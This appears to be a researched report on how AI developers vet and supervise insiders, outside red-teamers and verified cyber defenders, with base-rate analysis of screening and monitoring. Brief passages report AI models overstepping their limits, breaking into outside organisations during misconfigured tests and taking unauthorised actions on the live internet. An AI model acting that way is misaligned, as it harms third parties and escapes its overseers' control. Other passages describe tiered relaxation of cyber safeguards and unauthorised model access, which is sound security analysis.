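In July 2026, a year after the reports of tenting, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Hacktron said they then reached some internal systems, including the shared code store. OpenAI says the store holds no model weights. Limits on honest employees' access still matter, because an intruder who takes over an account can see whatever its owner can.

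### Which insiders do developers claim to stop?

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders its protections might not stop. Its ASL-3 Security Standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under a foreign government's control. According to its list of changes to the policy, the company widened the exclusion in May 2025 to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

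The policy counted an insider as "sophisticated" if they had permanent access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Ines, who maintains the weight servers in the earlier example, would therefore have been outside the standard's scope even if she knew little about hacking. Tom might have been too, depending on how his test environment worked.

The exclusion meant only that Anthropic did not claim the standard would stop an insider with that much access. Its plans from October 2024 still covered such people, with several levels of clearance, temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, central logs, a structured insider-threat programme and decoys such as fake model weights. Decoys are useful because almost nobody has an honest reason to open them. Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place, though it called the plans non-binding.

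Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording is not good evidence of its current position. The accompanying roadmap doesn't repeat the exclusion, but it also doesn't include a commitment to stop the people the exclusion covered. Anthropic hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats the roadmap's targets, including "eyes on everything", as public goals rather than firm commitments.

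Anthropic removes information about its current protections from the public version of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees. This helps departments work together on security, but it is in tension with least privilege because every full-time employee can read what the company considers useful to an attacker.

OpenAI claims to protect against insiders in general, but doesn't say how capable an insider its defences could stop. The evidence about Google is more indirect. Its employees, like OpenAI's, have received espionage warnings, and it helped found the Frontier Model Forum, which recommends least privilege, approval by several people and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Neither fact shows which insiders Google's own controls are meant to stop, or whether Google follows all of the Forum's advice.

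An outside estimate, in the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, is more generous than Anthropic's old wording. It places leading developers at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels, which it describes as enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not states. The estimate is one writer's judgement, and it treats insiders as a single group, although an office worker who copies a document and an engineer who runs the weight servers need very different defences.

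### What supervision costs

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Even short waits for approval add up. If 200 researchers each needed approval twice a week and waited half an hour each time, the company would lose up to 200 hours a week, as much as five full-time employees work. Some would do other work while they waited, but others would look for ways to avoid asking for approval.

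Anthropic built prototype environments that simulated extreme security and ran normal work in them to see how much productivity it would lose under much stricter rules. Early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were practical within one or two years, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). By October 2026 it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It has published no figure for the lost productivity, so outsiders can't tell how large the slowdown would be.

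The harm to trust is harder to measure. AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work openly, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of that openness to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Researchers who can't read a neighbouring team's work may repeat its mistakes, and those who think software is used to assess every message may stop asking awkward questions, including about safety. OpenAI seems aware of the practical side, since it wants its insider-threat engineers to balance preventive controls against "user friction".

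Both problems shrink if the strictest measures apply to only a few systems. Leah, who builds customer features with the public model, doesn't need a second person's approval to do her job. Tom can accept that someone will compare his requests with his assignment, particularly if he knows this in advance and his managers face the same scrutiny. Ines would work under the strictest rules, but the delays would matter less because few people need to copy model weights, and rarely in a hurry.

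## How are outside red-teamers vetted and supervised?

Outside testers work for someone else, often on computers that the AI developer does not control. The developer rarely interviews them or sees their personnel files. It relies on their employer's checks, on contracts, and on its own records of what they ask the model to do. Most of the evidence here comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their own programmes. Penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission, have worked under formal rules for much longer and offer a comparison.

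### Four kinds of outsider

Contracted evaluation firms such as Irregular get some of the deepest access, and they, not the developer, hire the people who use it. Developers don't publish these contracts, so outsiders cannot tell what background checks they require. But METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Requiring approval can keep dangerous details private, but it also lets the developer object to an unwelcome finding.

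An honest supplier can still cause harm. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests because a third party's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. One partner had built all four, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). Background checks on the partner's staff would not have found the fault, but a technical inspection before the first test might have.

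Government institutes vet their own staff. Britain's AISI has required new employees to pass the basic government check, preferred people who could also pass a Counter Terrorist Check, and asked for higher clearance for some posts. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has published less about its staff, but politics has affected who can work there. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic shares to become its director. He lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to the company, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

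Vetting staff does little to prevent a badly controlled test. In August 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5, running without safeguards, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic began its own analysis and planned an independent review by METR.

Most bug-bounty participants need little vetting because they attack products that anyone can use. Developers are stricter about sensitive subjects. When OpenAI offered a reward in 2025 for getting past its safeguards against biological misuse, it chose the participants and had them sign a confidentiality agreement covering their requests, the model's answers and their findings. A researcher who published early would have risked losing the reward and perhaps being sued. Invited firms can also work under direct supervision, as Cathedral's researchers do when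 they test OpenAI's defences alongside OpenAI's teams.

The largest group is verified defenders, who use the AI model to look for weaknesses in systems they protect or have permission to attack, rather than testing the model itself. The developer relaxes some of its filters for them.

| | Who vets the people | What they receive | What the developer can review | What may follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
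| Contracted firms | Mainly the firm; the developer's requirements are not public | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, and details of the filters | Requests sent through its own systems, but not everything on the firm's machines | Loss of access and of the contract |
| Government institutes | The government | Much the same, sometimes with a record of known vulnerabilities | Depends on where the tests run; terms are not public | An incident report; the developer may withhold its next model |
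| Invited researchers and bounty participants | Few checks for public bounties; selection for sensitive ones | Usually the public product | Account activity and the researcher's report | Loss of the reward and of future invitations |
| Verified defenders | The developer checks individuals; companies choose their own staff | Released models that refuse less | Requests and responses, unless it has agreed not to keep them | Loss of the special access |

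### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. OpenAI said that restrictions meant to stop attackers had also obstructed honest security work. Individuals could pass an automated identity check, a limited number of organisations could become partners, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only programme. Participants still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies and were subject to automated monitoring for suspicious activity.

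In April OpenAI widened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). It also added tiers, the highest of which required more evidence that a customer was a professional defender. Customers in those tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for defensive work and less likely to refuse requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described the change as a shift from restricting what models could do to verifying who used them.

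The programme grew quickly after that. OpenAI did not offer GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies at first, but within days it announced in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that it had given CAISI and AISI access for evaluations. The announcement also named early participants, including Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike. By the end of April, OpenAI planned to admit governments "at every level" and smaller organisations such as hospitals and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme* reported that in June OpenAI started a separate scheme for security vendors that build its tools into their own products.

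OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these rules:

| | No special access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only, with a few individual exceptions |
| Intended work | Reviewing and repairing code | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs | Authorised attacks on systems and controlled vulnerability research |
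| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

In the tests reported in OpenAI's system card, Daybreak Blue access raised Astra's completion of exploit requests to 92 percent. That result does not apply to independent researchers with Blue approval, because they do not currently get that version of Astra. OpenAI says it is working to offer it to them.

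After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and the user must then select it, usually for each request. Reduced refusals are off by default, so a security engineer drafting an ordinary email does not use the more permissive setting by accident. Organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from approved network addresses, which makes a stolen password less useful elsewhere.

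For OpenAI's trusted cyber access, individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and protect their account with a physical security key. The identity check includes a government document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI first set a 1 September deadline for the key, then extended it to 1 October for existing users. Anyone who removes the key can lose access and must then repeat the identity check.

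OpenAI has found at least one technical fault in its identity verification process. It withdrew Blue access from the affected people and asked them to reapply. It apologised and called the fault its own error, but did not publish how many accounts were affected or what the process had missed. Applicants who fail the check have little recourse, because OpenAI's support staff cannot override a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

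For companies, OpenAI reviews the organisation, and its administrator chooses which employees may use Daybreak. A company employee with the more powerful Red access may therefore have shown a passport only to an employer, while an individual with Blue access may have shown one to OpenAI. This is sensible if the employer screens its staff well, but OpenAI's published rules do not set a standard for that screening.

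Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell or share their access. OpenAI must largely automate enforcement of these rules because no human team could read all the text involved. NATO alone has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, though much of that use was presumably harmless.

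### Anthropic's access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely and initially offered it to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Other vetted security teams could apply for reduced safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models.

Nationality soon affected who could take part. By June Glasswing had about 200 members, including Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. The US government then ordered Anthropic to stop supplying certain models to foreign users without a licence, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. At least some members kept Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not publish the criteria for keeping it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited but learned that it could no longer have access. Its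 exclusion cannot have depended much on how reliable its individual staff were, because the order concerned foreign users in general.

Anthropic later let business customers use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This lets customers benefit from the model without being able to ask it for whatever they want.

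On 6 October Anthropic merged its two access schemes into a larger Cyber Verification Program, described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three tiers include Mythos 5.1. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to security teams and to individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and covers tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank payment networks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each organisation in that tier, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

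Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within days, while Red Team reviews may take weeks. An organisation that qualifies for Red Team Access can use the Defense tier while it waits. Even for approved organisations, the Red Team tier blocks requests that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as requests to deploy ransomware.

A reviewer's decision to approve a company for the Red Team tier makes a large difference to what the company can do with Claude. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten multi-stage attack exercises, five times each. Without special access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, they intervened in 46 attempts, and the model completed four. Under Red Team Access, they never intervened, and the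 model completed 34. The 46 interventions don't mean that Defense Access obstructs defenders, because these were attack exercises.

The two developers' programmes now look more alike than they did in April. Both reserve the most permissive access for organisations and let individuals apply only for a lower tier. They still differ in that Anthropic lets vetted individuals use its strongest released models with some filters relaxed, which OpenAI does not yet allow for Astra. OpenAI also describes no joint vetting with the government for Daybreak Red.

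OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to compromise on monitoring. Many companies want "zero data retention", which means the developer keeps no copy of their requests. A bank that asks a model about weaknesses in the bank's systems, for example, does not want the answers stored elsewhere. But without records, a developer cannot investigate past misuse. OpenAI treats zero retention as a separate permission, and customers who want it with GPT-6 Cyber must set up an additional safety system. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will combine zero retention with automatic monitoring for misuse. Eligible companies will keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until the system is available, organisations with an existing exemption for Mythos 5.1 can use the Cyber Verification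 Program without retention, so records may be missing for some of the most sensitive work.

### What an identity check establishes

Suppose Noor, an independent researcher, applies for Daybreak Blue. Her passport and the other checks give OpenAI good evidence that she is a real adult using her own name. Her security key makes it likely that the person who signs in next month is also Noor. If she misuses the model, OpenAI can close her account, recognise her if she applies again and give her name to the police.

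That may deter her, but it reveals no more about her plans than it would about a job applicant's. The BlackCat attackers worked for security firms of the kind these programmes are meant to admit. A record of reporting vulnerabilities, which Anthropic considers for individuals, is somewhat better evidence because it shows that a researcher has acted honestly before, though she may still have kept a flaw back to sell.

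Knowing who Noor is also doesn't show that she has permission. She could upload a program and say that her employer wants it tested, but someone who stole the program could make the same request. A penetration tester would normally have a signed agreement that names the systems and the dates. A developer could ask to see the agreement before relaxing the filters for an attack on a particular system, though this would be slow for routine work and a determined liar could forge the document.

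OpenAI's application form for companies asks about the organisation, the applicant and the intended use. On the form, OpenAI acknowledges that its measures may not prevent every misuse, but argues that they substantially reduce the risk when combined with its existing defences. That is plausible, because a known user has more to lose than an anonymous one. OpenAI has not published figures showing how large the reduction is.

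A trustworthy person can also lose control of an account. *OpenAI представила GPT-5.5-Cyber та фреймворк Trusted Access for Cyber*, an article in the Ukrainian technology magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, describes compromised trusted accounts as the programme's main remaining risk. The security keys are meant to reduce this risk, but they would offer less protection against a colleague who borrows an unlocked computer or a user who lets friends use the account.

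### The contractor's access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations, but on 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using it without authorisation since the day Anthropic announced the limited release. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used his credentials. The group worked out where to find the model with the help of details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

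Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person, supported by screenshots and a live demonstration. This is good evidence that the group could use the model, but weaker evidence for the rest of its report. The source said the group had avoided cybersecurity tasks, reportedly so that nobody would notice, and could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

In Anthropic's first statement, a spokesperson confirmed only that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment, according to a Reuters story carried by Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The company added that it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the supplier or affected its own systems. Later that month, according to VKTR, Anthropic still had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the company had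 ended the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

The Next Web later reported that data-labelling contractors had misused a key to Anthropic's models and that Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes. This is probably the same episode, since it also involves Mythos Preview and a tip from outside. However, The Next Web describes several contractors, rather than the forum group with one contractor's credentials described in the earlier account.

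In both accounts, Anthropic relied on a supplier to choose reliable people and control their access. Nobody has published how the supplier screened its staff, so it is unclear whether the screening was careless. The contractor may have passed every check that Anthropic would have run itself. The control over credentials failed more clearly, because a person with legitimate access could apparently extend it to people nobody had vetted.

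The number of organisations also understates how many people have access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies could probably use Mythos, and called a leak "bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). If each of 40 organisations had let 50 employees use it, 2,000 people would have had access. Lindner also said that China must already have the model. That doesn't follow, because the group that gained access reportedly had help from an insider and from leaked information, which an intelligence service might not have had.

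A developer that relies on suppliers could require them to screen staff to its own standard, tell it within a day when someone leaves, and let it inspect their records. It could also issue credentials to named people and tie each one to a particular device, so that it could see in its own logs when someone else tried to use them. OpenAI's use of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber follows a similar principle. Credentials tied to a person and a device would probably have done more in this case than requirements on the supplier, because they do not depend on the supplier noticing anything.

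### Older rules for penetration testers

Penetration testers and their clients have dealt with the same problem through accreditation. CREST, a non-profit body that began in Britain, assesses the methods, staff policies and data handling of security-testing companies. Its members sign a code of conduct, and CREST can discipline them after a complaint. It also examines individual testers, whose certificates expire unless they requalify.

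Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a stricter scheme, CHECK, for companies that test government systems and critical infrastructure. Testers need approved qualifications and security clearance, normally at the Security Check level, so clients get evidence of both skill and background. The government can require this because it is the customer, sponsors the clearances and can exclude a company from the work.

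The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important financial firms to let testers attack their live systems at least every three years. The testers must be reputable and have proven expertise. They must hold accreditation or follow a formal code of conduct, show through an independent audit or similar assurance that they protect the client's confidential information, and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. A bank that uses its own staff must bring in outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks may use only outsiders.

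AI developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit work to systems that the user has permission to test, approve organisations before giving them the most permissive access, and reserve the right to refuse. OpenAI's requirement for a physical security key is stricter than anything in the CREST code. (Its purpose is different, however, since it protects the account and does not assess the person.)

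Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to require CREST or CHECK accreditation, a qualified person in charge of each test, or insurance. No outside body hears complaints about red-teamers at AI developers. If Anthropic removed a tester for misconduct, OpenAI might admit the same person a week later without learning of the removal.

Insurance would matter more for AI testing than for bank testing. A bank that hires a careless tester mostly puts its own systems and customers at risk, so it has good reason to choose well. If an evaluator leaks access to a model that has no safeguards, the victims may be hospitals or companies that had no part in the contract. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to ask about the evaluator's staff, although it might also exclude small firms that cannot afford the premium.

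Copying the old accreditation schemes unchanged would not be enough, because their exams cover networks and software, and an expert in both may not know how a model's filters fail. Accreditation also tests competence much better than honesty. For example, Goldberg, the incident responder who joined BlackCat, would presumably have passed a technical exam.

### Should more people be allowed to test?

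OpenAI argues for wide participation. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said that the company should not be the "sole determinants of who gets access" to its tools and that defences should not be reserved for the largest companies (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). A small hospital needs to find its weaknesses as much as a large bank does. OpenAI also sells the tools, so it has a commercial interest in the wide access it argues for.

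Wide participation also produces more varied testing. Suppose each tester has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in a model's safeguards. The chance that at least one finds it is 33 percent with 20 testers and 98 percent with 200. The gain would be smaller if they all had the same training and tried the same things, which is a reason to include people who speak other languages or know other fields instead of adding staff from the same firms.

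Independence is a separate reason. Selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools, which Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes as a new centre of power in the industry. It also lets a developer choose who tests its models. A firm that hopes to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Government institutes can lose access too, as AISI did when Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before launch. Outsiders who need no permission can publish without worrying about losing access.

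Those who favour restriction reply that each additional person could leak access. If every tester had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2 percent with 20 testers and about 18 percent with 200. Restriction need not prevent useful work either. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, by Anthropic's count. That figure calls for some caution because Anthropic has an interest in its own programme and because finding a flaw does not repair it. Still, a few hundred organisations evidently did a lot of work.

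The right number of outside red-teamers depends on what a leak would expose. Anyone can look for jailbreaks in a public model without learning how its filters work, so a developer risks little by inviting thousands of people to try and paying those who succeed. Leaked access to an unreleased model without safeguards could do far more harm, and measuring what such a model can do requires specialists more than a crowd. A small group is easier to justify for that work, provided that the developer does not choose all its members and cannot stop them from publishing their conclusions.

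## Do vetting and monitoring catch the people they are meant to catch?

An AI developer might have 2,000 employees, two of whom will eventually turn against it. A check that flags 80 percent of people who will turn and 5 percent of everyone else would flag, on average, 1.6 of the two. It would also flag about 100 innocent people, because nearly everyone it covers is innocent, so only about 1.6 percent of its flags would be right.

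AI developers seem to have published no figures on how accurate their own checks are. The evidence on real checks comes mostly from US government agencies, British employers, banks and operators of critical infrastructure.

### Why most flags are wrong

How far an employer can trust a flag depends on three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of staff who will turn. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those people whom the check flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of innocent people whom it flags. The chance that a flagged person will really turn is:

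(*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The first bracket is the share of all staff whom the check flags correctly, and the second is the share whom it flags, correctly or not. In the example, 0.0008 divided by 0.05075 is about 0.016, so about 1.6 percent of flagged staff are flagged correctly. The table shows the results for the same company and check at other base rates.

| Base rate | People who will turn | Correctly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
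|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 100 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 100 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 160 | 90 | 64% |
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 800 | 50 | 94% |

Detectives usually face base rates near the bottom of this table, because they test people whom other evidence already implicates, while an employer that screens its whole staff faces rates near the top. An AI developer doesn't know its base rate, so it can't tell whether one in 60 of its flags is correct or one in 600.

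A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the company gives everyone flagged by the first check a second, equally accurate one. If the errors are independent, about five innocent people and, on average, 1.28 of the two who will turn fail both checks, so about 20 percent of the people flagged twice will turn. A third such check would raise that to 80 percent. But each check also clears some of the people who will turn, and three checks would miss almost half of them.

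In practice, different checks often produce the same errors. A credit search and an interview about money might both flag an innocent employee with large debts. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the innocent people the first had flagged, about 50 innocent people would fail both, and only 2.5 percent of the people flagged twice would be correctly flagged. An employer would learn more by combining the credit search with a different kind of evidence, such as a log of what the person asked a model to do.

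### The polygraph

Scientists have examined these problems most closely for the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. Several US agencies use it to screen staff who handle secrets. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and found it weak. It estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which asked people about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. Only four added general questions to imitate screening.

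The committee concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth much better than chance, but far from perfectly. It expected screening to be less accurate because the questions are vaguer. Someone who took a file home yesterday knows they did, but an honest employee may be unsure whether she has "ever" revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Job applicants are even harder to assess because the examiner has to predict their future conduct from answers about their past.

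To illustrate the consequences, the committee imagined testing 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies. It assumed the test scored 0.90 on an accuracy index where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The committee expected polygraphs to score lower in practice.

| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
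| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| To accuse few loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A more accurate test would reduce both, but the National Research Council found that the base rate matters far more than accuracy or the threshold. It calculated results for a less accurate test set to catch half of the liars. If half of a group of criminal suspects were guilty, 81 percent of those who failed would be guilty. If one employee in 1,000 were a spy, only 0.4 percent of those who failed would be spies.

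Passing a polygraph is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. In the committee's example, a random employee has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a spy. The chance is about one in 4,200 for an employee who passes the stricter test and about one in 1,250 for one who passes the more lenient test. Yet the committee found that polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believed that passing cleared a person. It thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, might easily have passed repeated tests of the kind the FBI introduced after his arrest.

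False positives can do lasting damage. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which in effect suspended the officers involved, sometimes for years. An official commission on FBI security described the effect on morale as devastating. Such losses would quickly hurt a small team of specialists. If an AI developer used a check with a 5 percent false-positive rate on 20 people who could copy its model weights, it would wrongly flag an average of one innocent person each time it ran the check.

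The committee advised agencies that kept using the polygraph for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors can use an imprecise screening test because they often have a better test for patients who screen positive, but polygraph examiners have no such follow-up test. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine screening methods, but found no serious research on how well combinations work. Its accuracy estimates are more than 20 years old, and newer methods might be more accurate, but they would have to be extraordinarily accurate to find one spy among 1,000 people without accusing many others.

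### When known insiders turned

Researchers have also studied known insiders to learn when and why they turned against their employers. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), examined cases from the UK and overseas to find out what could have prevented them, according to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*.

The results, published in 2013, count against relying on a single check at hiring. People who had no malicious intent when they joined carried out 75 percent of the insider acts, according to NPSA's *Personnel Security Maturity Model Guidance Booklet*. Many of these people had already worked for the organisation for some years. Even a perfect test of intentions at hiring would therefore have prevented at most a quarter of the acts. NPSA also reports that insiders acted on their own initiative in 76 percent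 of cases, and that only 6 percent of cases were deliberate infiltration.

That probably understates the value of screening, because the study covered only insiders and so left out any spy an employer had turned away. Infiltrators trained by a foreign intelligence service are also more likely to have escaped discovery.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied spies and other insiders in a similar way, using US Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017. Like the court cases, these leave out loyal staff, who may share the offenders' traits. Suppose that half of future insiders and 10 percent of other employees have serious debts. In the company of 2,000, a search for debt would find one future insider and 200 innocent people.

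Espionage cases are also scarce. One early US database covered fewer than 120 publicly acknowledged cases since 1945, too few to support confident findings about small groups such as exploit developers. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre for personnel security, studied psychological screening by reviewing unclassified literature and interviewing nine experts by telephone. That method collects professional opinion, but it can't establish whether a test at hiring predicts who will spy years later.

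Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme and the US Secret Service have produced most of the research on insider incidents, according to the 2018 survey *Insight into Insiders and IT*. In one sample of 51 cases that it describes, 24 were sabotage, 12 were fraud and three were both. Only six were thefts of intellectual property, the category closest to stealing exploits or model weights. Such a sample may reveal little about a red-teamer who sells what he knows.

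Motives also vary by industry. In financial firms, most insiders wanted money, according to CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004). In critical infrastructure, the most common motive was revenge, usually after something had gone wrong for the insider at work, according to Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles*. Peter Williams sold exploits for money and Joshua Schulte took revenge, both years after they had gained their employers' trust. An employer that looked only for debts or only for grievances would miss one of these motives.

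In the financial study, insiders planned 81 percent of the incidents in advance, and in 85 percent someone else, such as a co-worker, friend or relative, knew at least part of what was happening. In the British study, some organisations had made little use of their own audits, and in others one department knew about worrying behaviour and didn't tell the rest.

Colleagues can make the problem worse. In CREST's *In Pursuit of Insider Risk*, a debate hosted by a British security research centre, the psychologist Rosalind Searle described a technical employer where staff dealt with a difficult colleague by joking that the person was "007". She said the joke gave the colleague a way to fit in and unintentionally encouraged them to act like a spy. Nobody foresaw the result, partly because managers kept changing, but such signs are easier to see in hindsight.

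### Does continuous vetting do better?

If most known insiders turned against their employer after joining, employers have good reason to check people again. With reviews every five years, a serious debt that arises at a random time would go unexamined for two and a half years on average. Continuous vetting that searches credit records automatically might find it within weeks. Such vetting is no faster at finding a quarrel at work that leaves no outside record.

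Repeating a check also produces more false alarms. If a yearly check had a 5 percent false-positive rate and its errors were independent from year to year, an innocent employee would have a 23 percent chance of being flagged at least once in five years. That chance would be lower if the check kept flagging the same people, but those people would come under suspicion repeatedly.

The US government has enrolled millions of people in continuous vetting, but it doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of whether the programme finds more insider threats than the periodic reviews it replaced. Counts of enrolments or alerts don't measure this. An alert about a drink-driving arrest, for example, may be accurate and justify a conversation without revealing anything about espionage. For now, the main arguments for continuous vetting are its speed and the evidence that people change after they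 are hired.

An employer could also concentrate on the period after a serious event at work, such as a demotion or a formal warning. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 employees go through one in a year, including both future insiders. The original check, applied only to these 200, would flag an average of 1.6 future insiders and about 10 innocent people, so 14 percent of its flags would be right. Checking only this group would miss someone who steals for money and has no visible grievance. It could also deepen the resentment of an employee who has just lost a promotion. Paul Martin, a former head of the British authority that became NPSA, said in the CREST debate that early intervention should often be an offer of help rather than a disciplinary measure.

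### Software that looks for insiders

Monitoring software checks employees every working day, so even a low error rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones when few employees are threats. If it flagged an average of one innocent employee in 1,000 each day, a staff of 2,000 would generate two false alerts a day, or 500 over 250 working days. If two malicious insiders each set off one alert in the same year, only about one alert in 250 would be real.

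Researchers often test detection software on synthetic records, because employers seldom release real logs and may not know which of their staff are malicious. Carnegie Mellon's widely used data sets simulate the logins, emails and file use of an invented workforce that includes a few malicious insiders. Researchers know who these insiders are, so they can count every mistake the software makes. But a program can score well by learning how the designers imagined an insider would behave, even if real insiders behave differently.

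Even if the simulation were realistic, a good result on such data would be limited evidence for an AI developer, because ordinary office records contain nothing like the requests that Tom, the evaluator in the earlier examples, makes to an unprotected model. The software would have to learn which requests fit his assignment, and those would change with every new test. Martin said in the debate that many commercial products don't work, though he gave no test results. He also argued that software alone could never be adequate because insider risk involves managers, colleagues and every department.

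### Custom, deterrence and limits on access

The evidence is also weak for personnel security as a whole. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) says that the field depends heavily on established customs and practices, many with only limited evidence behind them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a preprint of the article, adds that practitioners are still struggling to find reliable signs that a person is becoming an insider. This is the judgement of experienced specialists, including Martin, who ran one of the institutions he is criticising. It is not the result of a systematic review, but it agrees with what the polygraph committee found about polygraph testing.

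Some familiar measures might backfire. Searle said that her research in Britain and Italy found more "moral disengagement", in which people persuade themselves that wrongdoing is harmless, in organisations with formal codes of conduct. Informal ways to report problems seemed to work better. This doesn't prove that codes cause bad behaviour, since organisations with a history of misconduct may be more likely to write them, but it suggests that employers shouldn't count a signed code as protection.

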